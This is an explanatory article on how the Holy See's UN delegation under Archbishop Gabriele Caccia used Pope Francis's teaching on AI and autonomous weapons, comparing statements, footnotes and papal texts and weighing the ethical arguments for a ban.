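# How Archbishop Gabriele Caccia's UN interventions draw on Pope Francis's teaching on AI and war

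## Who speaks for the Pope at the United Nations?

Archbishop Gabriele Caccia, an Italian diplomat of the Catholic Church, represented the Holy See at the United Nations in New York from his appointment in November 2019 until March 2026. In that time, governments at the UN argued over weapons that choose and strike their own targets, and Caccia's delegation quoted Pope Francis when it called for a treaty to prohibit them. Francis led the Church from 2013 until his death in April 2025, and devoted his message for the 2024 World Day of Peace to artificial intelligence. Working out how much of the delegation's case was the Pope's own is mostly a matter of comparing texts, but it also requires understanding Caccia's office, because a papal diplomat does not speak at the UN on his own behalf.

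### The Holy See and its seat

The Holy See is the central government of the Catholic Church and is distinct from Vatican City State, the small territory in Rome created by the Lateran Treaty of 1929. *The Holy See Celebrates 54 Years as Permanent Observer*, by the Holy See Mission, the archbishop's office in New York, describes the territory as "almost a pedestal" for the larger authority that rests on it. International law treats the Holy See as a legal person in its own right, which can sign treaties and exchange ambassadors. By 2021 it had diplomatic relations with 183 countries, according to *Catholic Social Teaching in Action* (Landry, 2021), lecture slides by a priest then on the mission's staff.

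The Holy See has been a Permanent Observer at the UN since 6 April 1964. The UN Charter makes no provision for observer states, and for forty years much of the Holy See's participation depended on courtesy. The General Assembly set out its rights in a resolution on 1 July 2004, which the Holy See Mission reproduces in *The Status of the Holy See at the United Nations*. The delegation may speak in the Assembly's general debate and on any item in a plenary meeting, though only after the last member state on the list. It may also reply to other speakers and circulate papers as official UN documents, but it may not vote or put forward candidates.

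The Holy See also has little power over draft resolutions. It may co-sponsor one only if the text refers to the Holy See, and the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* explains that even then it cannot be the sole sponsor. A resolution on autonomous weapons would not ordinarily mention the Holy See. Caccia could welcome such a draft, but he could not submit it or vote for it.

Despite the bar on voting, the Holy See can vote in some UN negotiations. Under the Secretary-General's note, it has the rights of a member state, including the vote, at conferences open to "all States", because it belongs to at least one of the UN's specialised agencies. It would therefore have a vote if governments ever negotiated a ban on autonomous weapons at such a conference.

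The mission presents observer status as the Holy See's own choice, made chiefly to preserve its neutrality in political disputes. But when the Holy See made tentative inquiries about joining the new organisation in 1944, US Secretary of State Cordell Hull replied that such a small state could not meet all the responsibilities of membership. The Holy See has never applied. The campaign group Catholics for Choice began lobbying against its observer status in 1999, arguing that the Holy See is a religious body and that no other religion has a comparable seat. Landry also reports that some Catholics are uneasy about the Church behaving like another non-governmental organisation.

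The delegation has no vote, so it has to persuade. Caccia's predecessor, Archbishop Bernardito Auza, described its influence as moral authority or "soft power" in an interview with Griffin (2015), *Vatican brings leaven of Gospel, experience of humanity to UN, says nuncio*. Auza thought the Church's network on the ground gave its words credibility. That claim is more plausible for refugees or poverty than for weapons engineering, where the Holy See has no such network and argues from ethics and law.

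### Caccia's post

Pope Francis named Caccia Permanent Observer in New York on 16 November 2019, and Caccia took up his duties two months later. He was the seventh person to hold the post (Holy See Mission, *Year in Review*, 2019). He had worked from 1993 to 2009 in the Vatican's Secretariat of State, which runs the Church's diplomacy, and had then served as nuncio, or papal ambassador, in Lebanon and the Philippines.

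Caccia's job covered many subjects besides disarmament. A newsletter from the Holy See Mission (2024) shows that in October 2024 alone he spoke on social development, crime, the rights of children, indigenous peoples, atomic radiation and nuclear weapons, among other things.

Francis's successor, Leo XIV, made Archbishop Gabriele Caccia nuncio to the United States on 7 March 2026, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments* (2026). The New York post stood vacant until 25 July, when Leo appointed Archbishop Christophe-Zakhia El-Kassis, previously nuncio in the United Arab Emirates and Yemen, according to the *Resignations and Appointments* bulletin of that day. The Holy See's UN statements on autonomous weapons after 7 March 2026, including the paper it submitted in Geneva that November, therefore fall outside Caccia's tenure.

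### New York and Geneva

The Holy See keeps a separate mission at the UN's offices in Geneva, with its own Permanent Observer. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero has held that post since 21 June 2023, according to GCatholic's *Holy See Representation*. News reports sometimes describe either Balestrero or Caccia as just the Vatican's envoy to the UN, so it is easy to attribute one man's words to the other.

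Three of the relevant forums meet in New York. The First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, debates every autumn and sends draft resolutions to the full Assembly. The UN Disarmament Commission meets in spring to discuss disarmament and issues recommendations, not treaties. The Security Council deals with particular conflicts and threats, but it also holds open debates at which states outside the Council may speak. Archbishop Paul Richard Gallagher, in effect the Pope's foreign minister, spoke for the Holy See at the Council's open debate on AI in September 2025 (Holy See Mission newsletter, 2025). He spoke instead of Caccia because of his rank, as senior officials from Rome take some of the larger occasions themselves.

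The detailed talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through protocols. A Group of Governmental Experts has done most of the work. Its task in 2026, set out in the agenda of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), was to formulate elements of an instrument "by consensus" and "without prejudging its nature". The group could draft text, but its mandate did not commit anyone to a treaty, and a single state could hold up the text.

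The Holy See also has a different standing in Geneva, where it has been a party to the CCW since 1997 rather than a guest of the General Assembly. Where parties decide by consensus, its agreement formally counts for as much as that of any military power. Its diplomats were using that position well before Caccia reached New York. Glatz's *Vatican official* reports that an earlier Geneva observer, Archbishop Ivan Jurkovic, urged the CCW's parties in a speech to prohibit autonomous weapons before they became a reality of war.

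Both missions draw on the same papal texts. Balestrero recalled the 2024 message in a statement to the expert group (Merlo, 2024, *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons*). At the group's next session, he cited the speech on AI that Francis had given to the G7 leaders in June (Balestrero, 2024, *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero*). Caccia may therefore have taken a phrase in a New York statement directly from the Pope or from colleagues in Geneva who had worked on the subject for years.

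### Autonomous weapons and human control

UN documents call these weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. The definition most delegations know omits the word "lethal" and comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the body that promotes the law of armed conflict. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors pick up a signal such as heat, movement or shape. The system compares the signal with a general "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle, and a match triggers the strike. The user does not know in advance exactly who or what the weapon will hit, when, or where.

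This test concerns what a weapon does, whether or not it uses artificial intelligence. Landmines meet it, as do some loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target, and the close-in guns that warships use against incoming missiles. The ICRC excludes weapons whose autonomy is limited to navigation or to locking on to a target that a person has already chosen. It also excludes decision-support software, which may use AI to propose targets but leaves the attack to people. A drone that a pilot flies from another continent is not an autonomous weapon either, provided the pilot still chooses the target and fires. The distinction matters for reading Caccia because his delegation moves between AI in war generally, remote-controlled weapons and LAWS in its statements, but the treaty it asked for concerns only LAWS.

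States have not agreed on a definition of "meaningful human control". The general idea is that a person should understand the weapon and the situation well enough, and have enough control over what happens, for the strike to be that person's decision. In practice, according to Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, the user needs to understand both the system and the place where it will operate, careful design cannot replace control at the moment of use, and a system may have to run at human speed. The ICRC similarly proposes limiting the types of target, the area and the duration of an attack, and requiring that someone be able to intervene in time.

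Governments disagree over how much human control is enough. One may be satisfied if a commander sets the limits beforehand and an operator watches a screen, while another may want a person to approve every strike, so delegations argue over the wording. The chair of the Geneva expert group has worked with "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase in the title of a background paper that Reaching Critical Will lists in *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025). In New York, the Holy See Mission (2025) spoke in May of decisions remaining under "meaningful human control". In October it asked for "meaningful human control and oversight" (Holy See Mission, 2025). Someone who can only watch and press a stop button has oversight, but delegations dispute whether that person has control.

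### Which papal texts carry most weight

A Vatican diplomat quoting the Pope may draw on several kinds of document. An encyclical is a formal teaching letter, now often addressed to everyone and not only to Catholics. Francis wrote four, including *Fratelli tutti* (2020), on human fraternity. An apostolic exhortation, such as Francis's *Evangelii gaudium* (2013), urges people to act on a teaching and often follows a synod, a consultative meeting of bishops. The World Day of Peace message, issued for 1 January every year since 1968, takes up a current theme. An address is a speech to a particular audience, such as the one Francis gave to the G7.

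By custom, an encyclical ranks highest, an exhortation somewhat below it, and messages and addresses lower again, though there is no official ranking. Form is only one factor. The Second Vatican Council, in its constitution *Lumen gentium* (1964), told Catholics to judge a Pope's intention by the character of the document, how often he repeats a teaching and his manner of speaking. A point that Francis made in a yearly message therefore carries more weight if he repeated it before the G7.

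Catholic theology also separates a moral principle from a practical judgment about how to apply it. A Catholic could accept the principle that a machine must not decide to kill a human being, yet doubt the judgment that states should sign a particular treaty by a particular year. Neither binds the governments listening in New York, but the distinction helps measure how firmly the Church had committed itself. In Caccia's time the main papal text on AI was a peace message. Leo XIV signed the encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* only in May 2026, after Caccia had left. *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (InfoVaticana, 2026) reports that the Holy See's diplomats then used the encyclical in Geneva.

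### How a statement comes to be written

The archbishop has help writing his interventions. Fr. Roger Landry, who worked at the mission from 2015 to 2022, helped draft the nuncio's speeches and UN interventions, according to the Holy See Mission's profile *Fr. Roger J. Landry* (2022). He worked on nine drafts in his first ten days. He put the length of an official intervention at four minutes, which leaves room for a position and a quotation or two but little argument.

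Interns at the Holy See Mission attend UN meetings and write reports, which the mission reviews and forwards to the Vatican. In the mission's *Reflections of past interns*, one described preparing such reports for the Secretariat of State "to inform decision-making". The Vatican also sends instructions to the mission, sometimes from the Pope himself. Auza told UN News, in *Diplomacy of the conscience*, that Francis had personally asked him to take an active part in negotiations on migration. No similar account has surfaced of Francis instructing Caccia on autonomous weapons.

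Neither the mission nor the Secretariat of State appears to have explained publicly whether Rome approves each speech before delivery, who in Rome signs it off, or whether the Pope sees any of the texts. Some form of clearance is likely, since it would be odd for a diplomatic service to call for a new treaty without its foreign ministry's consent. But that is an inference from how embassies generally work, and it doesn't show that Francis read a given speech.

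The statements clearly express the Holy See's position, and their standing doesn't depend on who delivers them. Under canon law, observers at international bodies are among the Holy See's representatives, and the speakers say "the Holy See" or "my Delegation". In 2019 the mission counted 85 interventions, of which Auza and the mission's diplomats gave 71. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Secretary of State, was among the other speakers. The Holy See Mission's *Statements* page lists two statements to the Disarmament Commission on 3 April 2024, one on nuclear weapons under Caccia's name and one on emerging technologies under the Holy See's name alone. The second is more important for AI, and calling its contents "Caccia's view" is shorthand for the view of the government he represented.

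That same text, the Holy See Mission's *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies*, puts a sentence on remote-controlled weapons and another on human oversight in quotation marks, each with a numbered note. The sentence between them, on why an autonomous weapon can never be a morally responsible subject, has no quotation marks or note.

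## What did Pope Francis teach about AI and war?

In his message for the 2024 World Day of Peace, Pope Francis wrote that autonomous weapons can never be morally responsible subjects. The claim grew out of a worry he had set out at length in a 2015 encyclical about the environment, that people were gaining power faster than they were learning to use it. Over the next nine years he applied this worry to autonomous weapons, at first in a single sentence, and moved from demanding human oversight to demanding a ban.

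### Power that outruns responsibility

In *Laudato Si*, Francis (2015) counted information technology among the abilities that have given humanity "tremendous power", though he said this power belongs to the few with the knowledge and money to use these abilities. He was concerned about weapons as well as pollution, and cited the nuclear bombs of the Second World War, the technology totalitarian regimes used to kill millions, and the deadlier arsenals of modern war. In paragraph 105, he drew on the theologian Romano Guardini to argue that modern people have not been trained to use power well, and that technology has developed faster than "human responsibility, values and conscience".

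Francis called the outlook behind this the technocratic paradigm. In its crudest form, it is the belief that every increase in power is progress. More fully, he described it as a person using logical procedures to gain control over an external thing and treating it as raw material. He thought this habit had spread from science into economics and politics, where people chase profit and specialists lose sight of the whole. Francis did not want to give up technology. He praised modern medicine and engineering, and insisted that people remain free to limit and direct what they build. But he denied that technical products are neutral, because they shape how people live in the societies that adopt them. His account can easily be extended to an autonomous weapon, whose sensors reduce a person to a heat signature or shape to be checked against a target profile, though he did not make that comparison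 in the encyclical.

Francis (2020), in *Video Message of His Holiness Pope Francis*, told the UN General Assembly on 25 September that LAWS "irreversibly alter the nature of warfare, detaching it further from human agency". He mentioned them in one sentence of a speech that also covered the pandemic, poverty, debt and refugees. He cited them as an example of new military technology that made the decline of cooperation between states more serious, and he did not ask for a ban or treaty on them. Still, the phrase about human agency contains the later argument in brief. He was troubled by the shrinking human role in killing, whether or not the weapons hit the right people.

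Eight days later he signed *Fratelli Tutti* (Francis, 2020), an encyclical that discusses new weapons only in general terms but goes much further on war itself. Paragraph 258 concerns the "just war", the Catholic tradition that permits force under strict conditions. There Francis put "new technologies" beside nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and left open whether they have given war a destructive power over civilians that nobody can control. He concluded more firmly that the risks of war will probably always outweigh its supposed benefits, so it is now very difficult to appeal to the old criteria for a just war.

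In the autumn of 2023 Francis was still treating weapons and AI separately. In September, Francis (2023) observed in *Message of the Holy Father to Cardinal Peter K.A. Turkson* that non-nuclear weapon technologies had "burgeoned", and he asked armies to use conventional weapons only for defence and never to aim them at civilians. He did not mention AI there, but he did a few weeks later in *Laudate Deum*, an exhortation on the climate crisis that the Vatican (2023) published on 4 October. He wrote that AI and other recent inventions start from the idea of a human being without limits, and that in this way the technocratic paradigm "monstrously feeds upon itself". In paragraph 24 he repeated that not every increase in power is progress, and recalled the "admirable" technologies that people had used to drop atomic bombs and annihilate ethnic groups, before turning to humanity's place in nature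 in paragraph 25.

### From oversight to a ban

Two months later, Francis (2023) brought the two subjects together in *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, his message for the 2024 World Day of Peace. Most of the message concerns civilian matters such as surveillance, jobs and education. In its fourth section, he warned that algorithms offer statistical approximations, not guaranteed predictions, and that a mentality devoted to efficiency can hide who is responsible for a decision. He turned to weapons in the sixth section.

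He began there with remotely operated weapons. He argued that remote control has dulled people's sense of the devastation these weapons cause and of responsibility for using them, and has made people colder about war. Francis offered no evidence for this psychological claim, and it is open to doubt. A drone crew may watch a person for days before a strike and see the aftermath on a screen, which most artillery crews never do. The claim also concerns weapons that a pilot still controls, so it cannot by itself justify a rule against autonomous ones. It works better as a warning that if distance weakens a person's sense of responsibility, removing that person from the decision could eliminate it.

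Francis made a different argument against lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which is that they "can never be morally responsible subjects." He called research on them a cause for grave ethical concern. He wrote that the human capacity for moral judgment is more than a collection of algorithms and cannot be reduced to a program. He therefore thought it imperative to ensure "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight" of weapon systems. He also warned that sophisticated weapons could reach terrorists or people trying to destabilise legitimate governments.

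Section 6 does not call for a ban. In section 8, Francis urged states to adopt a binding international treaty, but it was to regulate the development and use of AI "in its many forms", and he wanted it to encourage good practice as well as prevent harm. He had not yet asked for a treaty against autonomous weapons.

Pope Francis called for a ban on the use of lethal autonomous weapons on 14 June 2024, when he addressed the leaders of the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, in southern Italy. *An exciting and fearsome tool* (Francis, 2024) begins by noting that AI is a tool, and that people have used tools for good and ill since they first sharpened flints. Unlike a knife, which stays under its holder's control, AI can adapt to its task and make choices independent of the person using it. Francis therefore distinguished between a choice and a decision.

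For Francis, a machine makes a choice when it selects one of several possibilities by fixed criteria or statistical inference, but a human being can also decide. He called a decision "a more strategic element of a choice", which is not very clear, but he explained it through *phronesis*, the Greek philosophers' word for the practical wisdom needed to act well in particular circumstances. A navigation program makes a choice when it picks the faster of two roads, while a doctor judging whether a frail patient should have an operation makes a decision, because she has to work out which considerations matter and then answer for the result. Francis thought that decisions must always stay with people, even when they are urgent, and that human dignity depends on proper human control over what machines choose.

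He then turned to weapons. He said it was urgent to reconsider the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons and "ultimately ban their use", beginning with a commitment to "ever greater and proper human control". He closed the passage with the words "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." In his view a machine can choose but cannot decide, so he wanted to rule out letting a mere choice replace a decision to kill. He set no date for the ban, and it would cover the weapons' use but not their development, which he asked states only to reconsider. His call for human control was stricter than the peace message, which had asked for oversight.

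Later in the address Francis said that no innovation is neutral, which seems to conflict with his comparison with the knife. The two remarks are compatible if a tool's design settles some questions about its use. Engineers who build a weapon to select its own victims, for example, have already decided that no person needs to select them. Francis feared that AI would reinforce the technocratic paradigm, but he also told the leaders that they could make AI a "bulwark" against its spread.

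Francis told the leaders that he had a long and a short version of this text and would read only the short one, according to Rome Reports' *Pope denounces use of lethal autonomous weapons*. Catholic News Service's *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7* (2024) explains that speakers had time limits and that the full text went into the official record. The Vatican published both versions, the complete one under the Italian title *Uno strumento affascinante e tremendo* (2024). The short version kept the call for a ban, which Rome Reports and Catholic News Service both quote from his remarks. Catholic News Service also reports him saying that decision-making must always be left to the human person.

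The following month Francis repeated both passages, on decisions and on the ban, to a meeting in Hiroshima. *Message of the Holy Father for the “AI Ethics for Peace” Meeting* (Francis, 2024) quotes his G7 text at length and adds little to it, but repeating the call for a ban gave it more weight as Church teaching.

The last major text of Francis's pontificate on the subject is *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI and human intelligence. The Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education issued it with his approval in January 2025. The note repeats his G7 appeal and tightens the reasoning of his peace message, which had called research on LAWS a cause for concern and then turned to moral judgment. *Antiqua et Nova* states that the weapons are a cause for concern because they lack the human capacity for moral judgment.

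*Antiqua et Nova* also argues that autonomous weapons make war more viable, which works against the principle that war must be a last resort in legitimate self-defence and could set off a destabilising arms race. It takes seriously some AI researchers' fear that such technology might threaten whole regions or humanity itself, but treats misuse by malicious people as the more immediate danger. For AI in armaments generally, it calls for the "highest levels of ethical scrutiny". This is weaker than a prohibition, presumably because it covers every military use of AI, including software that only advises a commander.

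### The argument, step by step

Francis never set out his case as a series of premises. Its parts lie scattered over the peace message, the G7 address and *Antiqua et Nova*, and together they make an argument like this:

1. To kill a person deliberately is a grave moral act, so somebody must decide on it and answer for it.
2. Only a moral agent can do that, meaning someone who acts freely, has a conscience and accepts the consequences.
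3. A machine is not a moral agent. It makes technical choices, and better programming will not turn these into decisions.
4. An autonomous weapon selects its target and strikes without any person deciding on that strike.
5. So when such a weapon kills, nobody has made the decision that the killing required, and states should ban its use.

Francis took the first premise more or less for granted, and few governments would deny it. The second follows the definition of a moral agent in *Antiqua et Nova*. The third doesn't depend on any forecast of how capable AI will become, since Francis held that a machine remains a machine however "intelligent" it may be. That is an advantage, because predictions about what computers will never do have often been wrong. Someone who believes that an AI could one day be a moral agent will reject this premise, but that belief doesn't justify weapons that only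 match sensor readings to a profile.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. A commander who switches on an autonomous weapon has decided that it may destroy whatever matches a certain profile, in a certain area, for the next hour. Delegations that argue over meaningful human control are in effect arguing over whether that decision counts as deciding on each death.

A soldier might drop his rifle and raise his hands while a drone programmed to attack armed soldiers circles over his trench. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacking anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, provided he commits no hostile act and doesn't try to escape. The drone's software compares his posture, heat and movements with the examples in its training data and puts the probability that he is surrendering at, say, 85 per cent. Whether it strikes depends on a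 threshold that its designers chose months earlier, without seeing this man. If they told it to hold fire above 80 per cent, he lives, but if they set the threshold at 90, it strikes.

A human pilot looking at the same pictures might do no better. The man may have a broken arm and raise only one hand, or he may be faking. But the pilot has to ask what the gesture means and whether to risk believing him, and she may have to defend her answer in court. In Francis's terms, she makes a decision, while the drone makes a choice. At the G7, Francis discussed a similar problem with software that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. He said that people can surprise us by their actions and that a machine cannot take this into account. A soldier who was shooting ten seconds ago may surprise us in this way by trying to surrender. In the peace message, Francis also warned against letting algorithms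 set aside mercy and forgiveness, though he was writing about systems that rank citizens and not about combat.

### Would a machine obey the law better?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, would compare the drone with real soldiers rather than with the calm, conscientious pilot in the example. Soldiers are often exhausted and frightened, and some shoot people who are trying to surrender. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), Arkin argued that a robot might behave better. It has no need to protect itself, so it can wait for a second look where a soldier would fire first. It does not take revenge for a dead comrade. It could also combine information from many sensors faster than a person can, without discarding evidence that contradicts expectations. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each planned strike against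 rules taken from the law of war and block any strike that broke them. He did not claim that existing machines could do all this, and he has preferred a moratorium to a permanent ban while researchers find out whether machines can.

Suppose he is right and, to use numbers generous to his case, human troops wrongly kill ten of every hundred soldiers who try to surrender, while machines kill two. Insisting on human troops would then mean eight more deaths for every hundred attempted surrenders, and a Church that teaches the dignity of every person can't dismiss those deaths.

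The papal texts support the reply that a machine's accuracy, however high, does not make anyone responsible for what it does. This applies to the ninety-eight men the machine spares as much as to the two it kills, because no person decided about any of them. When a soldier shoots a man who has his hands up, a court can try the soldier, who may also come to regret it. When software does the same, investigators may find a threshold, a set of training images and several contractors, but no one who decided to shoot. The Vatican noted in *Antiqua et Nova* that it is hard to trace how a deep neural network, a program that learns from large numbers of examples, reached its result, which makes it hard to determine who is responsible.

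This reply alone, though, proves less than it seems to. In the same note, the Vatican stated that people who use AI for a task are ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated. If that is so, the commander who launched the drone is responsible for the two men's deaths, and Arkin can agree that machines are never moral subjects without changing his position. States could write the rule into law and punish commanders for what their machines do. That might be unfair to a commander who could not have foreseen the error, and prosecutors might struggle to prove their case, but courts already face such problems when equipment fails.

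The case against Arkin therefore also depends on Francis's claim at the G7 that a person must make the decision itself. If he is right, having someone to blame afterwards is not enough. Before a man is killed, someone must have considered whether that particular man should die. This claim concerns what people owe to one another, including their enemies, so no test of the drone's performance could prove or refute it. A sceptic will ask whether the eight men would have preferred to be shot by a human being.

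Francis's doubts about war itself gave his position a second defence. If war is hardly ever justified, a weapon that makes it easier to start a war could lead to more deaths over the years than it prevents in each battle. *Antiqua et Nova* supports this view with its argument about war as a last resort. However, this is a prediction, and neither the Vatican nor Arkin has shown whether such weapons would cause more deaths than they prevent.

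Francis also left open how much control is enough. A pilot who has four seconds to approve a target picked by software is formally in charge, but Francis's G7 address contains no test of whether she has actually made a decision. Nor did he discuss what states should do if a ban led to more deaths, or whether the ban should cover the automatic guns that defend ships against missiles and might hit a manned aircraft. Arkin, for his part, has to show that a machine will stay reliable in situations its testers never imagined, against enemies who will study what fools it. Whether it does better than soldiers also depends a good deal on which soldiers, and how well their army trained them.

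Francis's and Arkin's positions are partly compatible, because Francis's argument does not forbid a machine to stop a shot. A person could decide to fire and Arkin's governor could block the shot. This would save some of the people whom frightened soldiers now kill, and a human would still make every decision to kill. If the shooter is a drone, this arrangement needs a working radio link to its pilot, and armies want autonomous weapons partly because an enemy can jam that link.

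## Which of the Pope's words did Caccia bring to the UN?

On 3 April 2024, the Holy See's delegation gave a statement of about 400 words to a working group of the UN Disarmament Commission, which was beginning its discussion of emerging technologies. All eight of the statement's footnotes cite Pope Francis, five of them his message for the 2024 World Day of Peace. Francis had by then asked only for human oversight of autonomous weapons, and he called for a ban ten weeks later, at the G7.

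### Eight footnotes

The delegation began, as Francis had in 2015, with his line in *Laudato Si* about technology growing faster than human responsibility (note 1). In the Holy See Mission's published text, the delegation then asked states to work with international organisations to regulate new technologies "in a preventative manner", and to use them for justice and peace. The mission credits these points to the peace message in notes 2 and 3, which it marked "Cf." ("compare"), as they are paraphrases.

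Note 4 cites an address Francis gave in March 2023 to the Minerva Dialogues, a yearly meeting in Rome between Church officials and people who work in technology. The delegation quoted his remark that "a person's fundamental value cannot be measured by data alone". It used the remark to make a general point about human dignity, though it could easily have applied the remark to a weapon that checks people against a target profile.

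In note 5, the delegation quoted *Laudate Deum* on power and progress to the Disarmament Commission but replaced the Pope's remark about atomic bombs with an ellipsis. The quotation resumes in the next paragraph, where he wrote that the world around us "is not an object of exploitation". The delegation may have wanted this later sentence because it contains the words "technocratic paradigm".

The delegation then turned to weapons. It quoted the peace message on remote control, which Francis thought had produced an "even more cold and detached approach" to war (note 6), and on the need for human oversight of weapon systems (note 7). Between these quotations, in a sentence not marked as a quotation, the delegation called lethal autonomous weapon systems a fundamental ethical concern because they "can never be morally responsible subjects capable of complying with international humanitarian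 law". The words up to "subjects" are from the same section of Francis's peace message, which does not contain the words about the law.

The delegation turned Francis's moral claim into a legal one that is easier to dispute. A car's software can keep to the speed limit without any understanding of the law, and Arkin could make the same argument about a machine that never fires on a surrendering soldier. The delegation did not explain why such behavior would not count as compliance. It also objected only to LAWS "that lack the appropriate human control", even though human control does not make a weapon a moral subject. The objection makes sense if the person in control supplies the responsibility that the machine lacks. The delegation probably meant this, since it went straight on to Francis's demand for oversight.

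The working group dealt only with international security, but the delegation again broadened the subject. It borrowed a phrase from the peace message (note 8) to connect new technologies with human rights and the meaning of human existence. The delegation argued that states that ignored these would struggle to build confidence in one another.

Listeners without the printed text would have heard Francis's name twice, for the line from *Laudato Si* and for the technocratic paradigm. The delegation attributed both quotations about weapons to him only in the footnotes.

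The same day, the Holy See's delegation addressed the Commission's other working group, on nuclear arms. Its *Statement at the opening of Working Group I on Nuclear Weapons* (2024) quoted Francis's judgment that even the "mere possession" of nuclear weapons is immoral. Francis had not yet written anything so categorical about autonomous weapons.

### Who was speaking

No record confirms that Caccia delivered the 3 April statement on emerging technologies. The Holy See Mission's newsletter for April 2024 lists his speech in the Commission's general debate on 2 April and six in the General Assembly's legal committee between 1 and 4 April, but it does not mention the statement. He may have given it, or one of his diplomats may have done so while he was elsewhere.

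The United Nations' official verbatim record, *Disarmament Commission 394th meeting* (2024), confirms that Caccia spoke on 2 April, but it does not show clearly which words he borrowed. The mission's version, the Holy See's *Statement at the United Nations Disarmament Commission* (2024), puts several borrowed passages in quotation marks and identifies them in nine footnotes. The UN's editors left out the footnotes and all the quotation marks except a stray closing one after "equilibrium of trust". The speech never names Francis, so a diplomat who read only the UN record would take the Pope's sentences for Caccia's.

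The mission's footnotes also need checking. Caccia used the peace message's appeal for a treaty on AI, but the footnote reads "Idem", meaning the same source as the previous note. That note cites a paper the Holy See submitted to the weapons talks in Geneva in 2021. On a strict reading, the mission attributed the Pope's sentence to this paper by its own diplomats.

### Dignity, conscience and the Rome Call

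On 21 February 2024, six weeks before the working group met, the Holy See hosted a lunchtime event on AI at UN headquarters. The printed speech, the Holy See's *AI* (2024), does not name the speaker, though Caccia, as head of the host mission, was the obvious person to give it. The speaker summarised the peace message, then seven weeks old, for an audience interested mainly in development. He passed on Francis's hope that AI could help against poverty, disease and climate change. He also repeated Francis's request for vigilance about misuse "such as surveillance, discrimination, or warfare", but reported nothing else that Francis had written about weapons.

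Most of the speech paraphrases the Pope, sometimes loosely. Caccia cited the Pope's 2018 message for World Communications Day as a warning against "technological determinism", but that message was about fake news and journalism. He presented as his own a sentence that comes almost word for word from the Minerva Dialogues address, saying that human dignity should be the "key criterion" for judging new technologies. The only direct quotation he acknowledged was from *Fratelli Tutti*, on the "basic structures" in human nature that support our development and survival. This quotation draws on natural law, the Catholic tradition that people can work out basic moral truths by reason, whatever their religion, so it suits an audience of governments.

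In October 2024 the Holy See's delegation returned to weapons in the general debate of the First Committee, where it quoted one line of the peace message: "there can be no escaping serious ethical questions related to the armaments sector". Francis had used that line to introduce his argument about remote control and moral responsibility, but the delegation made the argument in its own words. It said that human beings should control lethal autonomous weapons because people "guided by individual conscience" are uniquely placed to ensure that the weapons are used lawfully. This is close to Francis's reasoning about moral agents, but it rests on a claim about who will obey the law, and Arkin argues that frightened soldiers often don't obey it.

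*Prospect of Giving Machines Autonomy to Inflict Harm Raises Serious Moral Concerns*, published by the UN's press office that day, takes its title from a sentence by the Holy See's delegation. It leaves Francis out of the summary and identifies the speaker only as the Holy See's "delegate".

On 28 January 2025, the Holy See (2025) delivered a statement on humanitarian law that helps with a question the delegation had left open the previous April. The statement concerns attacks on civilians and blocked aid, and does not mention AI. All four footnotes cite speeches that Francis gave to ambassadors at the Vatican. But the delegation said that compliance with humanitarian law "is rooted in the moral obligation to guarantee respect for the human person". If that is right, complying means recognising an obligation to the person in one's sights as well as producing lawful results, and a machine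 that is not a moral subject can't recognise such an obligation. This conclusion supplies the step missing from the sentence of 3 April, although the delegation did not draw it, and a military lawyer might answer that the law judges what soldiers do, whatever they feel about it.

Caccia's two speeches on AI in May 2025 were about its civilian uses. The Holy See (2025) published the 6 May speech without naming the speaker, but the mission's newsletter for that month (Holy See Mission, 2025) confirms that he gave both. Francis had died on 21 April and the cardinals did not elect Leo XIV until 8 May, so there was no Pope on either day. Caccia relied on texts by Vatican departments and did not quote Francis directly in either speech, although he could still have done so during the vacancy.

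On 6 May, at a meeting of the UN's Economic and Social Council, Caccia drew mainly on the Rome Call for AI Ethics. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that studies medical and scientific ethics, signed this document in February 2020 with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and an Italian government ministry. Caccia listed its principles as transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability and privacy, and cited it as an example of governments and companies agreeing on an ethical basis for later laws.

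These six principles suit hospitals and banks better than battlefields. An autonomous weapon could be reliable and treat everyone who matched its target profile impartially, and still be the kind of machine Francis wanted to ban. Responsibility comes closest to his objection, but a company can meet that duty by naming someone to answer for the product, while Francis wanted a person to make each decision to kill.

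The following day, at a forum on science and development, Caccia (2025) cited *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's note on AI, three times in *Statement by H.E. Archbishop Gabriele Caccia*. He used it to define the technocratic paradigm as the belief that technology alone can solve the world's problems, and to warn that AI could strengthen a "medicine for the rich". If basic services came to depend on AI, he argued, people who could pay for advanced, personalised tools would pull further ahead of those who still had trouble getting online. He also worried that automatic solutions would discourage people from helping one another and arguing things out. Here Caccia applied Francis's complaint about technical power in the hands of the few to clinics and public offices.

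### What the diplomats left out

Francis opened the peace message with the Book of Exodus, in which God's Spirit gives people skill in every craft, and he traced human dignity to the belief that God made people in his own image. He headed the section on weapons with a question about turning swords into ploughshares, an allusion to Isaiah. The delegation repeated none of this in the Disarmament Commission or the First Committee. It appealed to dignity in nearly every statement, but the closest it came to a theological reason was in January 2025, when it spoke of "inherent God-given dignity".

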